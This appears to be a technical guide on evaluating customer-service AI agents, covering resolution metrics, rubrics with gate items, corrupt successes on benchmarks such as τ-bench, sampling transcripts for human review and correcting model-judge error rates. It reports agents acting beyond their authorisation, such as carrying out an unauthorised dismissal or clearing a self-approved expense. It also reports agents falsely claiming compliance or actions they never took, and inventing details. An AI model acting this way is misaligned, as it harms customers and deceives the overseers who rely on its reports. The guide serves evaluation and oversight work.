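If a shop pays its supplier for each resolution, the definition of a resolution also determines the bill. The contract should state how long a customer must be silent before the case counts as resolved, whether a repeat contact cancels the charge, and whether an action the agent reports must appear in the shop's records.

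Live customer service leaves some evidence of outcomes. A shop has no goal state for its whole database, but an approved refund should produce a row in the refunds table, and a changed address should appear on the order. A program can look for these records after each conversation. This check doesn't help when the customer only asked a question, because correct and wrong answers leave the same records.

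### From 700 closed conversations to 540

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month, and 700 close without a human. Within seven days, 120 of those 700 customers return with the same problem. The shop's records show that 60 of the 700 conversations lack an action that should have followed, such as a refund. Twenty conversations are in both groups, so the shop must avoid subtracting them twice:

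700 − (120 + 60 − 20) = 540

The resolution rate is 70% if the shop counts closed conversations and 54% if it also requires no repeat contact and complete records. At one dollar per resolution, the bill would be $700 under the first definition and $540 under the second. The record check finds 40 failures that a check for repeat contacts alone would have missed, because those customers hadn't returned within the week.

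The 540 still includes customers who gave up. If 200 of the 540 confirmed that their problem was solved and the other 340 said nothing, the true number of solved problems could be between 200 and 540, assuming the confirmations are right. The shop can narrow this range by contacting some of the silent customers. If 40 out of 50 chosen at random say the problem is solved, the estimate is 200 + 0.8 × 340, or 472, with a 95% interval of about 430 to 500. The estimate would be less reliable if many customers ignored the question, because those who answer may differ from those who don't.

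The count of repeat contacts can be too high or too low. It is too high if it includes customers who wrote again about a different order, so a person or a program has to check whether both contacts concern the same problem. If 30 of the 120 returning customers had a new problem and their records were complete, the total would rise to 570. The count is too low if it misses customers who phone or write from another email address. Seven days may also be too short for a refund, since a customer might wait longer for the money before complaining.

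The shop also has to decide whether to count conversations or problems. If a customer writes on Monday and again on Wednesday about the same kettle, and the agent pays the refund only the second time, the agent's resolution rate is 50% by conversation and 100% by problem. Counting conversations is better for finding failed attempts, while counting problems better shows how many customers eventually got what they needed. If the shop counts problems, it should also report how many contacts it took to resolve them.

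## Writing a rubric for accuracy, policy compliance and resolution

The evaluator needs a rubric that covers the conversation and the tool record as well as the end state. A correct row in the refunds table doesn't show whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether a supervisor approved the payment first, or whether the agent told the customer the truth about when the money would arrive.

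The step an agent misses can be a legal duty. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute after a bank customer reports an unauthorised transaction. The bank wants written confirmation of any oral report, so Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, requires it to tell the customer this and give an address. Only one agent gives the customer this information. The dispute records are identical, but the other agent's customer doesn't know to write to the bank.

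### A rubric for the kettle refund

The shop's policy requires the identity and warehouse checks before a refund, and a supervisor's approval for refunds above $75, as in the split-payment example. The rubric below has three items on accuracy, three on policy compliance and two on resolution.

| Item | Evidence | Grader | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| 1. Every action the agent says it took matches a successful tool call | Messages, tool record | Model | Yes |
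| 2. Every amount, date and card number the agent states matches the shop's records | Messages, order and refund records | Model | No |
| 3. Every rule the agent states is in the policy | Messages, policy | Model | No |
| **Policy compliance** | | | |
| 4. Before the refund, the identity tool returned "verified" for the person who placed the order | Tool record | Program | Yes |
| 5. Before the refund, the warehouse system listed the kettle as received | Tool record | Program | Yes |
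| 6. Before the refund, a supervisor approved the $80 | Approval log, staff list | Program | Yes |
| **Resolution** | | | |
| 7. The database has exactly one new refund, $80 to card 4417, and no other change except to the ticket | Database before and after | Program | Yes |
| 8. The agent answered each of the customer's questions or passed it to someone who could | Messages, ticket | Model, or a supervisor if the policy has no answer | No |

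A gate is an item that fails the whole trial if the agent doesn't meet it. The gates here are the items whose failure could cost someone money or leave the customer with a false idea of what the agent did. Another shop might also make item 3 a gate, for example if its customers make expensive decisions based on what the agent says about warranties. For the items that a model grades, Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension.

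Items 4 to 6 require a particular result, because an agent can run a check and ignore what it finds. In Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund, the agent only has to call the identity tool, so it would meet that requirement even if the tool found no match. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent ignoring what it found in a test of how well agents follow company handbooks. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. When a vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial, it searched for the written authorisation, found none, and went ahead.

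Item 6 includes the staff list because of another case from the same study. A handbook required a manager's approval for certain expenses above $5,000, and a junior analyst had posted an approval for their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted it, mistook the analyst for the finance controller, and cleared the expense. This trial would have passed an item that required only "an approval message".

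### Items that two experts would grade alike

Anthropic's rule that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task also applies to each rubric item. The table lists four vague items with more precise replacements.

| Vague item | How two experts could disagree | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent verified the customer | One accepts a name and order number typed in the chat, and the other wants a result from the identity tool | Item 4 |
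| The agent was honest | One excuses an accidental misstatement | Item 1 |
| The agent resolved the problem | One looks at the refund, and the other at whether the customer seemed satisfied | Items 7 and 8 |
| The agent showed empathy | They have different ideas of how warm a reply should be | If the customer expressed frustration, the agent acknowledged it in its next message |

The last replacement captures less than the original, since an agent can acknowledge frustration coldly. But the graders will agree more often, and the shop can have a person read a sample of conversations to catch what it misses.

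An agent's real mistakes are a good source of rubric items. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built a support agent for a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the errors into 14 yes-or-no checks. One is whether the agent confused the inviter with the invited friend, and another is whether it left out when the bonus would arrive. The researchers kept the ten checks that flagged more than 5% of the agent's conversations and flagged the agent significantly more often than human operators.

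Those checks then replaced the general score for rule-following that had been used to train the agent. The share of answers that a model judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The precise checks may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers added a penalty for missing the customer's need at the same time.

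Each item also needs an "unknown" verdict for missing evidence, like the "undetermined" verdict for claims in an agent's report. Anthropic recommends giving model judges this option so that they don't invent an answer. If the tool record is complete and contains no identity check, item 4 fails. If a fault deleted ten minutes of the record, item 4 is marked "unknown", and a person can look for the check in the identity system's log.

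When some verdicts on a gate are unknown, the evaluator can report the pass rate as a range. If 80 of 100 trials pass, 12 fail and 8 remain unknown, the pass rate is between 80% and 88%. Counting the unknown verdicts as passes would let an agent benefit from lost records, while counting them as failures would blame the agent for a fault in the logging.

### Weighted sums and gates

Suppose the agent refunds the $80 correctly but skips the identity check, and never claims to have done it. It meets seven of the eight items, or 87.5%. The trial passes if the evaluator adds up the items and sets the pass mark at 80%, but fails if item 4 is a gate.

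Average scores over many trials can hide a required check that an agent always skips. On a rubric of eight equally weighted items, an agent that skips only the identity check in every trial averages 87.5%. An agent that gets every item right in seven trials out of eight and every item wrong in the eighth has the same average. If the identity check is a gate, meaning that failing it fails the whole trial, the first agent's pass rate is 0% and the second's is 87.5%.

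The shop could give the identity check more weight. If the weights add up to 1 and a trial passes with a score of at least T, failing one item is enough to fail the trial only when

weight of the item > 1 − T

With a pass mark of 0.8, the identity check needs a weight above 0.2 so that failing it alone brings the score below the pass mark. The kettle rubric has five gates, and five weights above 0.2 would add up to more than 1. The shop would have to raise the pass mark. At 0.85, for instance, the gates would take more than 0.75 of the total, leaving less than 0.25 for the other three items. Stating the gates separately is simpler, and readers can see which failures the shop won't accept.

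When a score averages several measures, good results on one can offset serious failures on another. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) averages five measures, including dialogue quality and the rate of critical business risks, such as promising too much or wrongly admitting that the company is liable. GPT-5.2 scored 70.58 out of 100 overall, although 40.6% of its replies in the risk test contained a critical risk. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a lower risk rate, 33.9%, but also a lower overall score, 67.24. An extra half point on the five-point scale for dialogue quality offsets a ten-percentage-point increase in risky replies. The risk test uses conversations chosen to provoke such replies, so the rates in ordinary service are probably much lower.

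Partial credit is still useful to the agent's developers. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. Neither customer gets the refund, but the first agent may need only one fix. Partial credit also helps compare agents that all fail most trials, since their pass rates would all be close to zero.

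In the kettle example, the evaluator can combine the two methods. A trial fails if it misses any of the five gates. Otherwise, it gets a score from 0 to 3 on the other items. The evaluator also publishes the pass rate for each item, so a developer can see whether the agent usually goes wrong at the identity check or the refund.

### Corrupt successes on τ-bench

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often a gate would overturn a success on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Three models attempted each task four times. The researchers evaluated the trials along four axes:

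- *Utility* is whether the agent completed the task by the benchmark's own standard.
- *Efficiency* covers costs such as time, tokens and redundant tool calls.
- *Interaction quality* covers the customer's experience, such as whether the agent respected the customer's wishes.
- *Procedural integrity* covers whether the agent followed the policy and told the truth.

A success counts as corrupt if it fails any of six yes-or-no checks. Two concern interaction quality: the agent followed the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. The other four concern integrity: the agent's actions obeyed the policy, its statements about the policy were true, it did what it said it had done, and the data it reported matched the tool results. The gated score of a trial is the product

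gated success = success × check 1 × check 2 × … × check 6

where each factor is 0 or 1. The table shows how this changes the success rate and pass^4. The last column is calculated from the rounded success rates.

| | Success | Gated success | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 | Successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% | 56% |
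| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. In retail, the gate also reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi, because Mistral completed more tasks but broke the rules far more often. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks without a violation in at least one of four trials, but only 24% in all four.

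GPT-5 was also the judge for the six checks, including those on its own trials, which might have favoured it. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had labelled corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. In some of the others, the agent had only used different words from the policy, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". The researchers checked only the violations that the judge reported, so their review doesn't show how many the judge missed.

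False alarms matter more when a trial has to pass several checks. If each of six checks wrongly failed 3% of clean trials, and these errors were independent, the checks together would reject 17% of clean trials (1 − 0.97⁶). That is a reason to use programs for gates where possible, as the kettle rubric does for four of its five gates.

The size of the corrupt share also depends on which violations the gate includes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats all violations as equally serious, and suggest weighting them by risk. In Kimi's corrupt airline successes, 48% of the violations were false statements about the policy, and 30% were actions that broke it. The kettle rubric doesn't fail a trial for a false statement about the policy, so it would count fewer of the same conversations as corrupt successes.

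### Strict grading under a long handbook

Panavas and colleagues wrote 65 office tasks in finance, insurance and similar fields, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They changed the rules from task to task, such as who can approve a payment, so that an agent couldn't rely on a handbook it had seen before. Programs check 824 criteria, of which 592 require an outcome and 232 prohibit one. In one task, the agent has to schedule three interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events, and the final calendar must contain exactly 286.

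A trial passes only if it meets every criterion. Of the thirty model configurations tested by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting passed the most trials, at 36.2%. The highest-scoring model from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%.

Agents can score this low while following most of the rules. The tasks average 12.7 criteria, so an agent that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 35% of trials (0.92^12.7). Strict pass rates from rubrics of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, and adding minor items to a rubric lowers the pass rate even if the agent's work stays the same.

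When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per trial, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9% to about 46%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 21.5% to about 32%. About three in ten of Opus 4.8's failed trials had missed a single criterion, compared with about one in eight of GPT-5.5's. A developer would want to know this, since the strict scores are almost equal. But the researchers advise against using the looser rule to decide whether to deploy an agent, because the missed criterion is often an approval or a mandatory stop. If a rubric made only those criteria mandatory for a pass, an agent could pass despite minor misses but would still fail for serious ones.

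Sometimes the right outcome is to do nothing. Under one handbook, requests to an insurer could not include laboratory results more than six months old, and the results in the file were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the results, then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". The kettle tests should include a customer whose parcel hasn't reached the warehouse. For that task, item 7 requires an empty refunds table, and the agent passes by explaining the delay.

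### Which steps to require

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite in its customer-support benchmark, JourneyBench, which represents each procedure as a graph of tasks and the permitted transitions between them. A loan application, for example, goes through an identity check, a credit check, a review of the applicant's finances and a risk assessment before the decision. An agent that skips the risk assessment may give the customer the loan they wanted, but the lender has taken on an unknown risk.

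The score for a conversation is

score = correct parameters / expected parameters, if the tool calls match the expected sequence exactly, and 0 otherwise

A parameter is a value that the agent passes to a tool, such as an applicant's number. A conversation scores zero if any call is missing, extra or misplaced. Across 703 conversations, GPT-4o averaged 0.564 when its prompt contained the whole procedure, and 0.717 when software gave it one step at a time with only the tools for that step. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 with the step-by-step software, which was higher than GPT-4o's score without it. These models are old, but the result suggests that a company can enforce some steps in software instead of relying on the agent to follow them. For example, the kettle shop could build a refund tool that works only after the identity tool has returned "verified".

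Requiring the agent's steps to match one exact sequence would be too strict for the kettle refund. The policy requires an identity check, a warehouse check and an approval before the refund, but these can happen in any order. Exact matching would therefore fail five of the six valid sequences. It would also fail an agent that harmlessly looked up the customer's order twice.

To decide whether to require a step, the evaluator can look for the sentence in the policy that demands it.

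| Possible requirement | Does the policy demand it? | In the rubric? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before the refund | Yes | Yes, as a gate |
| Verify identity before checking the warehouse | No | No |
| Find the order with one particular search tool | No | No |
| Send a confirmation email | No | Only if the shop adds it to the policy |

Anthropic's sample refund evaluation requires the agent to send a confirmation message, which is fair if the refund policy also requires one. Its sample coding evaluation requires the agent to call specific tools to read a file, edit a file and run the tests. An agent that fixed the bug correctly through the command line would fail, although users would have no reason to object. Anthropic included these checks to show the range of possible graders, and says that coding evaluations normally rely on tests and a rubric for code quality.

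If the shop wants a step that the policy doesn't mention, it should add the step to the policy the agent receives, so that the agent doesn't fail for breaking a rule it couldn't have known about. The evaluator also has to use the current rules. In the interview task, the handbook's author had changed the procedure by email, so an agent that followed the old text would fail.

CXBench, the source of the bank dispute, applies this test to regulations. Yu and colleagues wrote 53 *rule cards*. Each has a legal citation and lists the situations the rule covers, the behaviour it requires and the evidence to look for. The card for the dispute cites Regulation E, and the evidence is a message with the address for written confirmation. Programs check the order of events and the use of tools, and a model judges what the agent told the customer.

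In 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also met every process requirement, so four out of five successful runs had a process failure. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 met both standards in 21.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.3%. Differences between models are uncertain with 120 runs each, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant.

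For 329 of the 466 corrupt runs, the model judge was the only component that rejected the run, so the result depends heavily on its accuracy. An expert agreed with 95.4% of the judge's decisions to fail a run, but the researchers measured this on the same 120 runs they had used to refine the judge. Yu and colleagues also caution that a failed check doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

One of their experiments shows how a requirement that isn't in the law can largely determine a score. Normally, the agent prepares a request, the customer confirms it, and the benchmark's software submits it. GPT-5.4 met both standards in 20.8% of runs under this arrangement, but in only 0.8% when it could submit requests itself. The second figure rose to 18.3% after the researchers removed checks that the benchmark had added and that concerned only how requests were submitted.

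### Past replies as an answer key

A shop with thousands of old conversations might use its employees' replies as the correct answers. This is risky because the employees could see records that the agent can't. Stoianov and colleagues split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and had a model check each claim against the documents and customer records available to their agent. The model fully verified 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims.

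About half of the unverified claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete, and others relied on unwritten rules. Most of these claims were probably true, since a manual review found operator errors in at most about 5% of the examples it covered. In a test on 100 examples, about a third of the checking model's flags were wrong, and it missed a tenth of the real gaps. If those rates hold for the whole set, about 18% of claims lack full support, not 25%.

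Suppose an employee told a customer, "Your $80 refund has gone through and will arrive by Thursday." The employee saw the date on the payment company's website, which the agent can't open. If the evaluator uses this reply as the answer key for a similar case, an agent loses marks for admitting it doesn't know the date and may gain them for making one up.

Stoianov and colleagues found the same effect in training. They rewarded copies of their agent in different ways and used a model judge to check the answers.

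| What the reward measured | Answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules | Outcomes that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating any of the operator's claims | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Repeating the operator's verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Repeating any claims, and having evidence for its own | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Repeating verified claims, and having evidence for its own | 32.5% | 68.3% |

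Removing the unverified claims from the key helped, but requiring evidence for everything the agent said helped much more. Otherwise, the agent could invent details without being penalized. The safer agents also addressed the customer's need less often, so a team that measured only helpfulness would have chosen the agent with the most unsupported claims.

The researchers' later reward gave more weight to evidence. Its core was p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p measures how well the evidence supports the agent's claims and c is the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers none of the operator's claims still earns 0.3, because a correct reply can differ from the operator's.

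Sounding like an operator wasn't a good sign of success either. One version of the agent, trained to match the structure and tone of operators' replies, won 74.2% of comparisons on that measure against the version the company finally deployed. But with real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the final version, and experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its reviewed conversations, compared with 0.9%.

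Old replies can still suggest rubric items if the evaluator checks each claim in them. The table shows these checks for a longer version of the employee's reply.

| Claim in the old reply | Evidence available to the agent | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| "Your $80 refund has gone through" | The refunds table | Keeps it as something the agent should tell the customer |
| "It will arrive by Thursday" | None, because only employees can open the payment company's website | Leaves it out, and asks whether the agent could have access |
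| "I've also waived the return postage" | No rule in the policy | Asks a supervisor, who either adds the rule or confirms that the employee made an exception |

For claims about rules, the evaluator should use the current policy. A reply from last year may have been correct then and wrong now.

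## Sampling transcripts and tool actions for human review

Programs and model judges can apply a rubric to every conversation, but people still have to check their verdicts, and no shop can have staff read 10,000 conversations a month. Which conversations they should read depends on what the shop wants to know. Reviewers need a random sample to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, because only random selection lets them generalise to the conversations they haven't read. If they want to find the most damaging mistakes, they need a targeted sample of conversations where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm.

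A random sample contains too few rare actions to study them well, and a sample of the riskiest actions is a poor basis for estimating the overall error rate. Suppose the agent deleted a customer's account in 60 of the 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 400 would contain about two or three of these, so the reviewers would learn almost nothing about deletions. If they read the 400 largest refunds instead and find 40 mistakes, the shop can correct those 40, but it can't use the 10% rate to estimate errors in the other 9,600 conversations.

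For the kettle shop, the obvious targets are large refunds, deletions, access to customers' data, and disputed grades, such as a trial that the program passes and the model judge fails. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of UK AISI, METR and other evaluators, suggests others, including trials that barely passed or failed, tasks whose result changes from one attempt to the next, and runs that hit a tool error or a length limit. It also recommends reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

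### Estimating the rate from flagged and unflagged conversations

A detector, meaning any program or model that flags suspicious conversations, can serve both purposes if reviewers also read some of the conversations it didn't flag. Suppose it flags 800 of the 10,000. Reviewers read a random 200 of the flagged conversations and a random 200 of the others, and call a conversation bad if it fails the shop's rubric.

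| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Read | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Bad among those read | 120 (60%) | 4 (2%) | 124 |
| Estimated bad in the whole group | 480 | 184 | 664 |

The estimate is 664 bad conversations, or 6.6% of the total. Counting only those in the flagged group would give 480, or 4.8%, and miss more than a quarter of the bad conversations. Dividing the 124 bad conversations found by the 400 read would be even less accurate, giving 31%, because half of the sample came from the flagged group, which makes up only 8% of all conversations.

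The detector's recall needs the same weighting. The detector flagged 120 of the 124 bad conversations that reviewers found in the sample, an unweighted recall of 97%. But each flagged conversation in the sample represents 4 from that month, and each unflagged one represents 46. With those weights, the detector caught an estimated 480 of 664 bad conversations, or 72%.

These figures are uncertain, mostly because of the four bad conversations in the unflagged group. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

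SE = √( Σ N² p(1 − p) / n )

where the sum runs over the two groups, N is the size of a group, n is the number read, and p is the share of those that were bad. The flagged group alone would have a standard error of 28 conversations and the unflagged group 91, for a combined 95. Reading another 200 unflagged conversations would cut the combined error to about 70 if the rates stayed the same. Another 200 flagged ones would cut it only to 93.

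Doubling the standard error to get an interval doesn't work well with only four cases, because the true rate could be much higher than 2% but can't be much lower. A method designed for small counts gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5.0% for the unflagged group and 5.4% to 9.5% for all conversations. The flagged-only figure of 4.8% is below the interval for all conversations.

A simple random sample of 400 would also give a valid estimate. But it would contain only about 27 bad conversations for the developers to learn from, and its standard error would be about 125 conversations. The detector therefore improves the estimate even though four in ten of its flags are false alarms.

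The shop can add targeted groups to the same calculation. If reviewers read all 60 conversations with a deleted account, those become a third group, whose count is exact. The shop then has to remove them from the other two groups to avoid counting them twice. This works only if the shop sets its rule for choosing the group before anyone reads. A reviewer who follows a hunch from one conversation to the next may find serious mistakes, but can't tell how common they are.

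### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose reviewers read 300 random conversations, look for refunds to the wrong card, and find none. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no such refund in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper bound = 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. For 300 conversations, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, so as many as 100 of the month's 10,000 conversations could contain a refund to the wrong card. To lower the bound to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read 3,000 conversations and find no such refunds.

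Reading a random sample is therefore a poor way to rule out rare disasters. A targeted check works much better here, because a program can compare the card on every refund with the card on the order. The rule also holds only if reviewers notice the mistake when they see it. If they catch only half of the wrong cards, the bound doubles to 2%.

### Cheap detectors

The detector can be a word-pattern classifier instead of a language model. The one Advani used outperformed the model judges and takes about a millisecond per trial, compared with about four seconds for a judge, so a team could run it on every conversation. He reports that it finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of reviewing.

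| Share of trials flagged | False successes the classifier found | False successes the best judge found | The most any judge could have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 22% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 44% |

The last column, calculated from Advani's figures, shows that the comparison is unfair to the judge. At a 10% flag rate, 50% of the classifier's flags and 58% of the judge's were correct. Given the share of false successes each found, this implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test trials but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of trials can find only 22% of the false successes. The judge's 13% is still poor, since flagging trials at random would find 10%. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier also led on that measure.

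The classifier and the judge also made partly different mistakes. A weighted average of their scores, with three quarters of the weight on the classifier, raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. This gain is small, given that it requires a judge call on every trial.

A shop can't download such a classifier and use it as is. When Advani trained it on airline trials and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the method. The classifier relies on words such as product and tool names, which differ between businesses. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought the simplest version back to between 0.79 and 0.83. A classifier trained on trials by 2024 models also did worse on trials by newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73.

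The detector also catches only the kinds of failure its training labels cover. Advani trained it to tell false successes from real ones, not to flag a correct refund that skipped the identity check. The shop would find such failures by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, which is a reason to keep doing so every month even when the detector seems to work well.

### What to read first

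The order below for reading a sampled conversation leaves the agent's explanation until last, as with the model judge. A reviewer who started with the closing message would read the record already expecting to find a refund.

| Order | The reviewer reads | Question for the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's request | What did the customer ask for, and what did they agree to? |
| 2 | The policy in force that day | What has to happen before a refund? |
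| 3 | Each tool call that changed something, and the lookups before it | Did the agent know enough to pay $80 to this card? |
| 4 | The end state | Is there one new refund, and did anything else change? |
| 5 | The agent's messages, then its chain of thought | Did it tell the customer the truth, and why did it go wrong? |

The reviewer records a verdict on the work after step 4 and a separate verdict on the agent's statements after step 5. For a coding agent, the policy is the project's contribution rules, the calls in step 3 are those that edited files or pushed code, and the end state is the final patch with its test results.

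*SABER* gives evidence that the calls in step 3 deserve the most attention. In its τ-bench runs, only about one step in six changed anything, such as a booking or a refund. The rest were lookups and messages. The researchers measured each trial's deviation as the difference between its number of state-changing actions and the number in a successful trial of the same task. They measured deviation in the other actions the same way, then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each kind of deviation affects the odds of success.

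| Model | Benchmark | Drop in the odds per state-changing deviation | Drop in the odds per other deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |

The odds of success and the success rate fall by different amounts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. With Claude Sonnet 4's retail figures, one extra or missing state-changing action lowers those odds to 0.32 to 1, a success rate of 24%. One extra or missing lookup lowers them only to 3.64 to 1, a success rate of 78%.

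This result follows partly from how τ-bench grades. It compares databases, and a lookup can't alter a database, so a redundant lookup can hardly cause a failure. A skipped identity check counts as a missing lookup, so τ-bench wouldn't detect it, though it would matter to the shop. The figures therefore support reading the state-changing calls first, but not skipping what came before them. The measure also counts missing actions. When an agent claims a refund it never made, there is no refund call to read, so the reviewer should list the changes the request called for and check that each was made.

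*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise test for step 3. An action is supported only if the agent had already established every fact the action required, about the right customer or charge. In the paper's example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2, but looks up a different charge, C1, for the same amount, $49.99. The refund of C2 may be correct and go through, but nothing the agent read showed that C2 was a duplicate. A reviewer who looked only at the refund and the end state would pass it, even though the same agent might later refund a valid charge.

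Their benchmark suggests that agents often get this step wrong. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code correctly judged whether a proposed action should go ahead in 97.7% of cases, but it met all the requirements in 60.3% when it had to gather the evidence itself and then take one action. A program could grade these cases because each came with a list of the required facts. In live service, the reviewer has to work out that list from the policy.

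### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers may disagree about whether a conversation is bad, so the shop should have both read some of the same ones. The share of verdicts that match is easy to compute but can mislead, since two people who call nearly everything fine will agree most of the time whatever they read. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

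The agreement score is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose both reviewers read 100 flagged conversations and 100 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both say bad | 55 | 1 |
| Only the first reviewer says bad | 5 | 1 |
| Only the second reviewer says bad | 5 | 1 |
| Both say fine | 35 | 97 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 98% |
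| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.49 |

In the flagged group, each reviewer calls 60% of the conversations bad. If they decided independently, they would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The unflagged group has higher agreement but a much lower kappa, because both reviewers call most of those conversations fine and would often agree by chance. Of the three conversations in that group that at least one reviewer called bad, they agreed on only one. Three cases are too few to conclude much, so a report should give the full table and not just kappa.

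Kappa doesn't show which reviewer is right, so the disagreements are worth reading. Two reviewers who misunderstand the policy in the same way will have a kappa of 1. If one reviewer fails a conversation because the refund confirmation was abrupt, the rubric is probably too vague. If a reviewer overlooked a cancelled subscription, the rubric is fine and the reviewer needs more time. Some disagreements come from different standards and won't go away. For example, maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of human fixes that their projects had already merged.

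Dubois and colleagues advise using several reviewers for subjective qualities such as tone, but say one careful person is enough for objective facts. To measure agreement among more than two reviewers, they suggest Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. They also recommend hiding the detector's verdicts from reviewers and showing the conversations in random order.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

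Once people have labelled a sample, the shop can measure how often its model judge is wrong and correct the judge's pass rate. Two figures are necessary. *Sensitivity* is the share of good trials that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad trials that it fails. The true share of good trials, p, then follows from the judge's observed pass rate by the same correction as for maintainers who accept some bad patches:

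p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and it passes 80% of trials, the true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%.

The judge wrongly passes about 7% of all trials and wrongly fails about 4%, so the errors nearly cancel and the correction here is only three points. The errors don't cancel for a weaker agent. If the judge passes 50% of that agent's trials, its true pass rate is only 31%.

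The corrected pass rate can't be more certain than the error rates used to calculate it. If the specificity of 0.70 comes from 50 bad trials, of which the judge correctly failed 35, its 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.81. The true pass rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 80%, even if the other two figures were exact. Bad trials are usually scarce in a random sample, so the evaluator can also use the flagged ones to estimate specificity, but has to weight them, as with the detector's recall.

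The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new trials as on the labelled ones, which may not hold when the agent changes. If a new version writes more convincing reports and the judge's specificity drops to 0.50, the same observed 80% means a true rate of 67%. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the error rates no longer apply or that the samples were too small. If people have read samples of both the trials the judge passed and the trials it failed in the current batch, the evaluator can instead use the calculation for flagged and unflagged conversations, which doesn't need this assumption.

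### What reading transcripts has revealed

A single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, so evaluators have built software to help people find the parts worth reading. Transluce's tool, Docent, has a model read each transcript against a written rule. According to its documentation, users can refine a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the model and record human labels on specific runs. Inspect Scout, an open-source library built by UK AISI with Meridian Labs, searches transcripts with text patterns or models. It can check the results against human-labelled examples and accepts logs from other software, including Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation.

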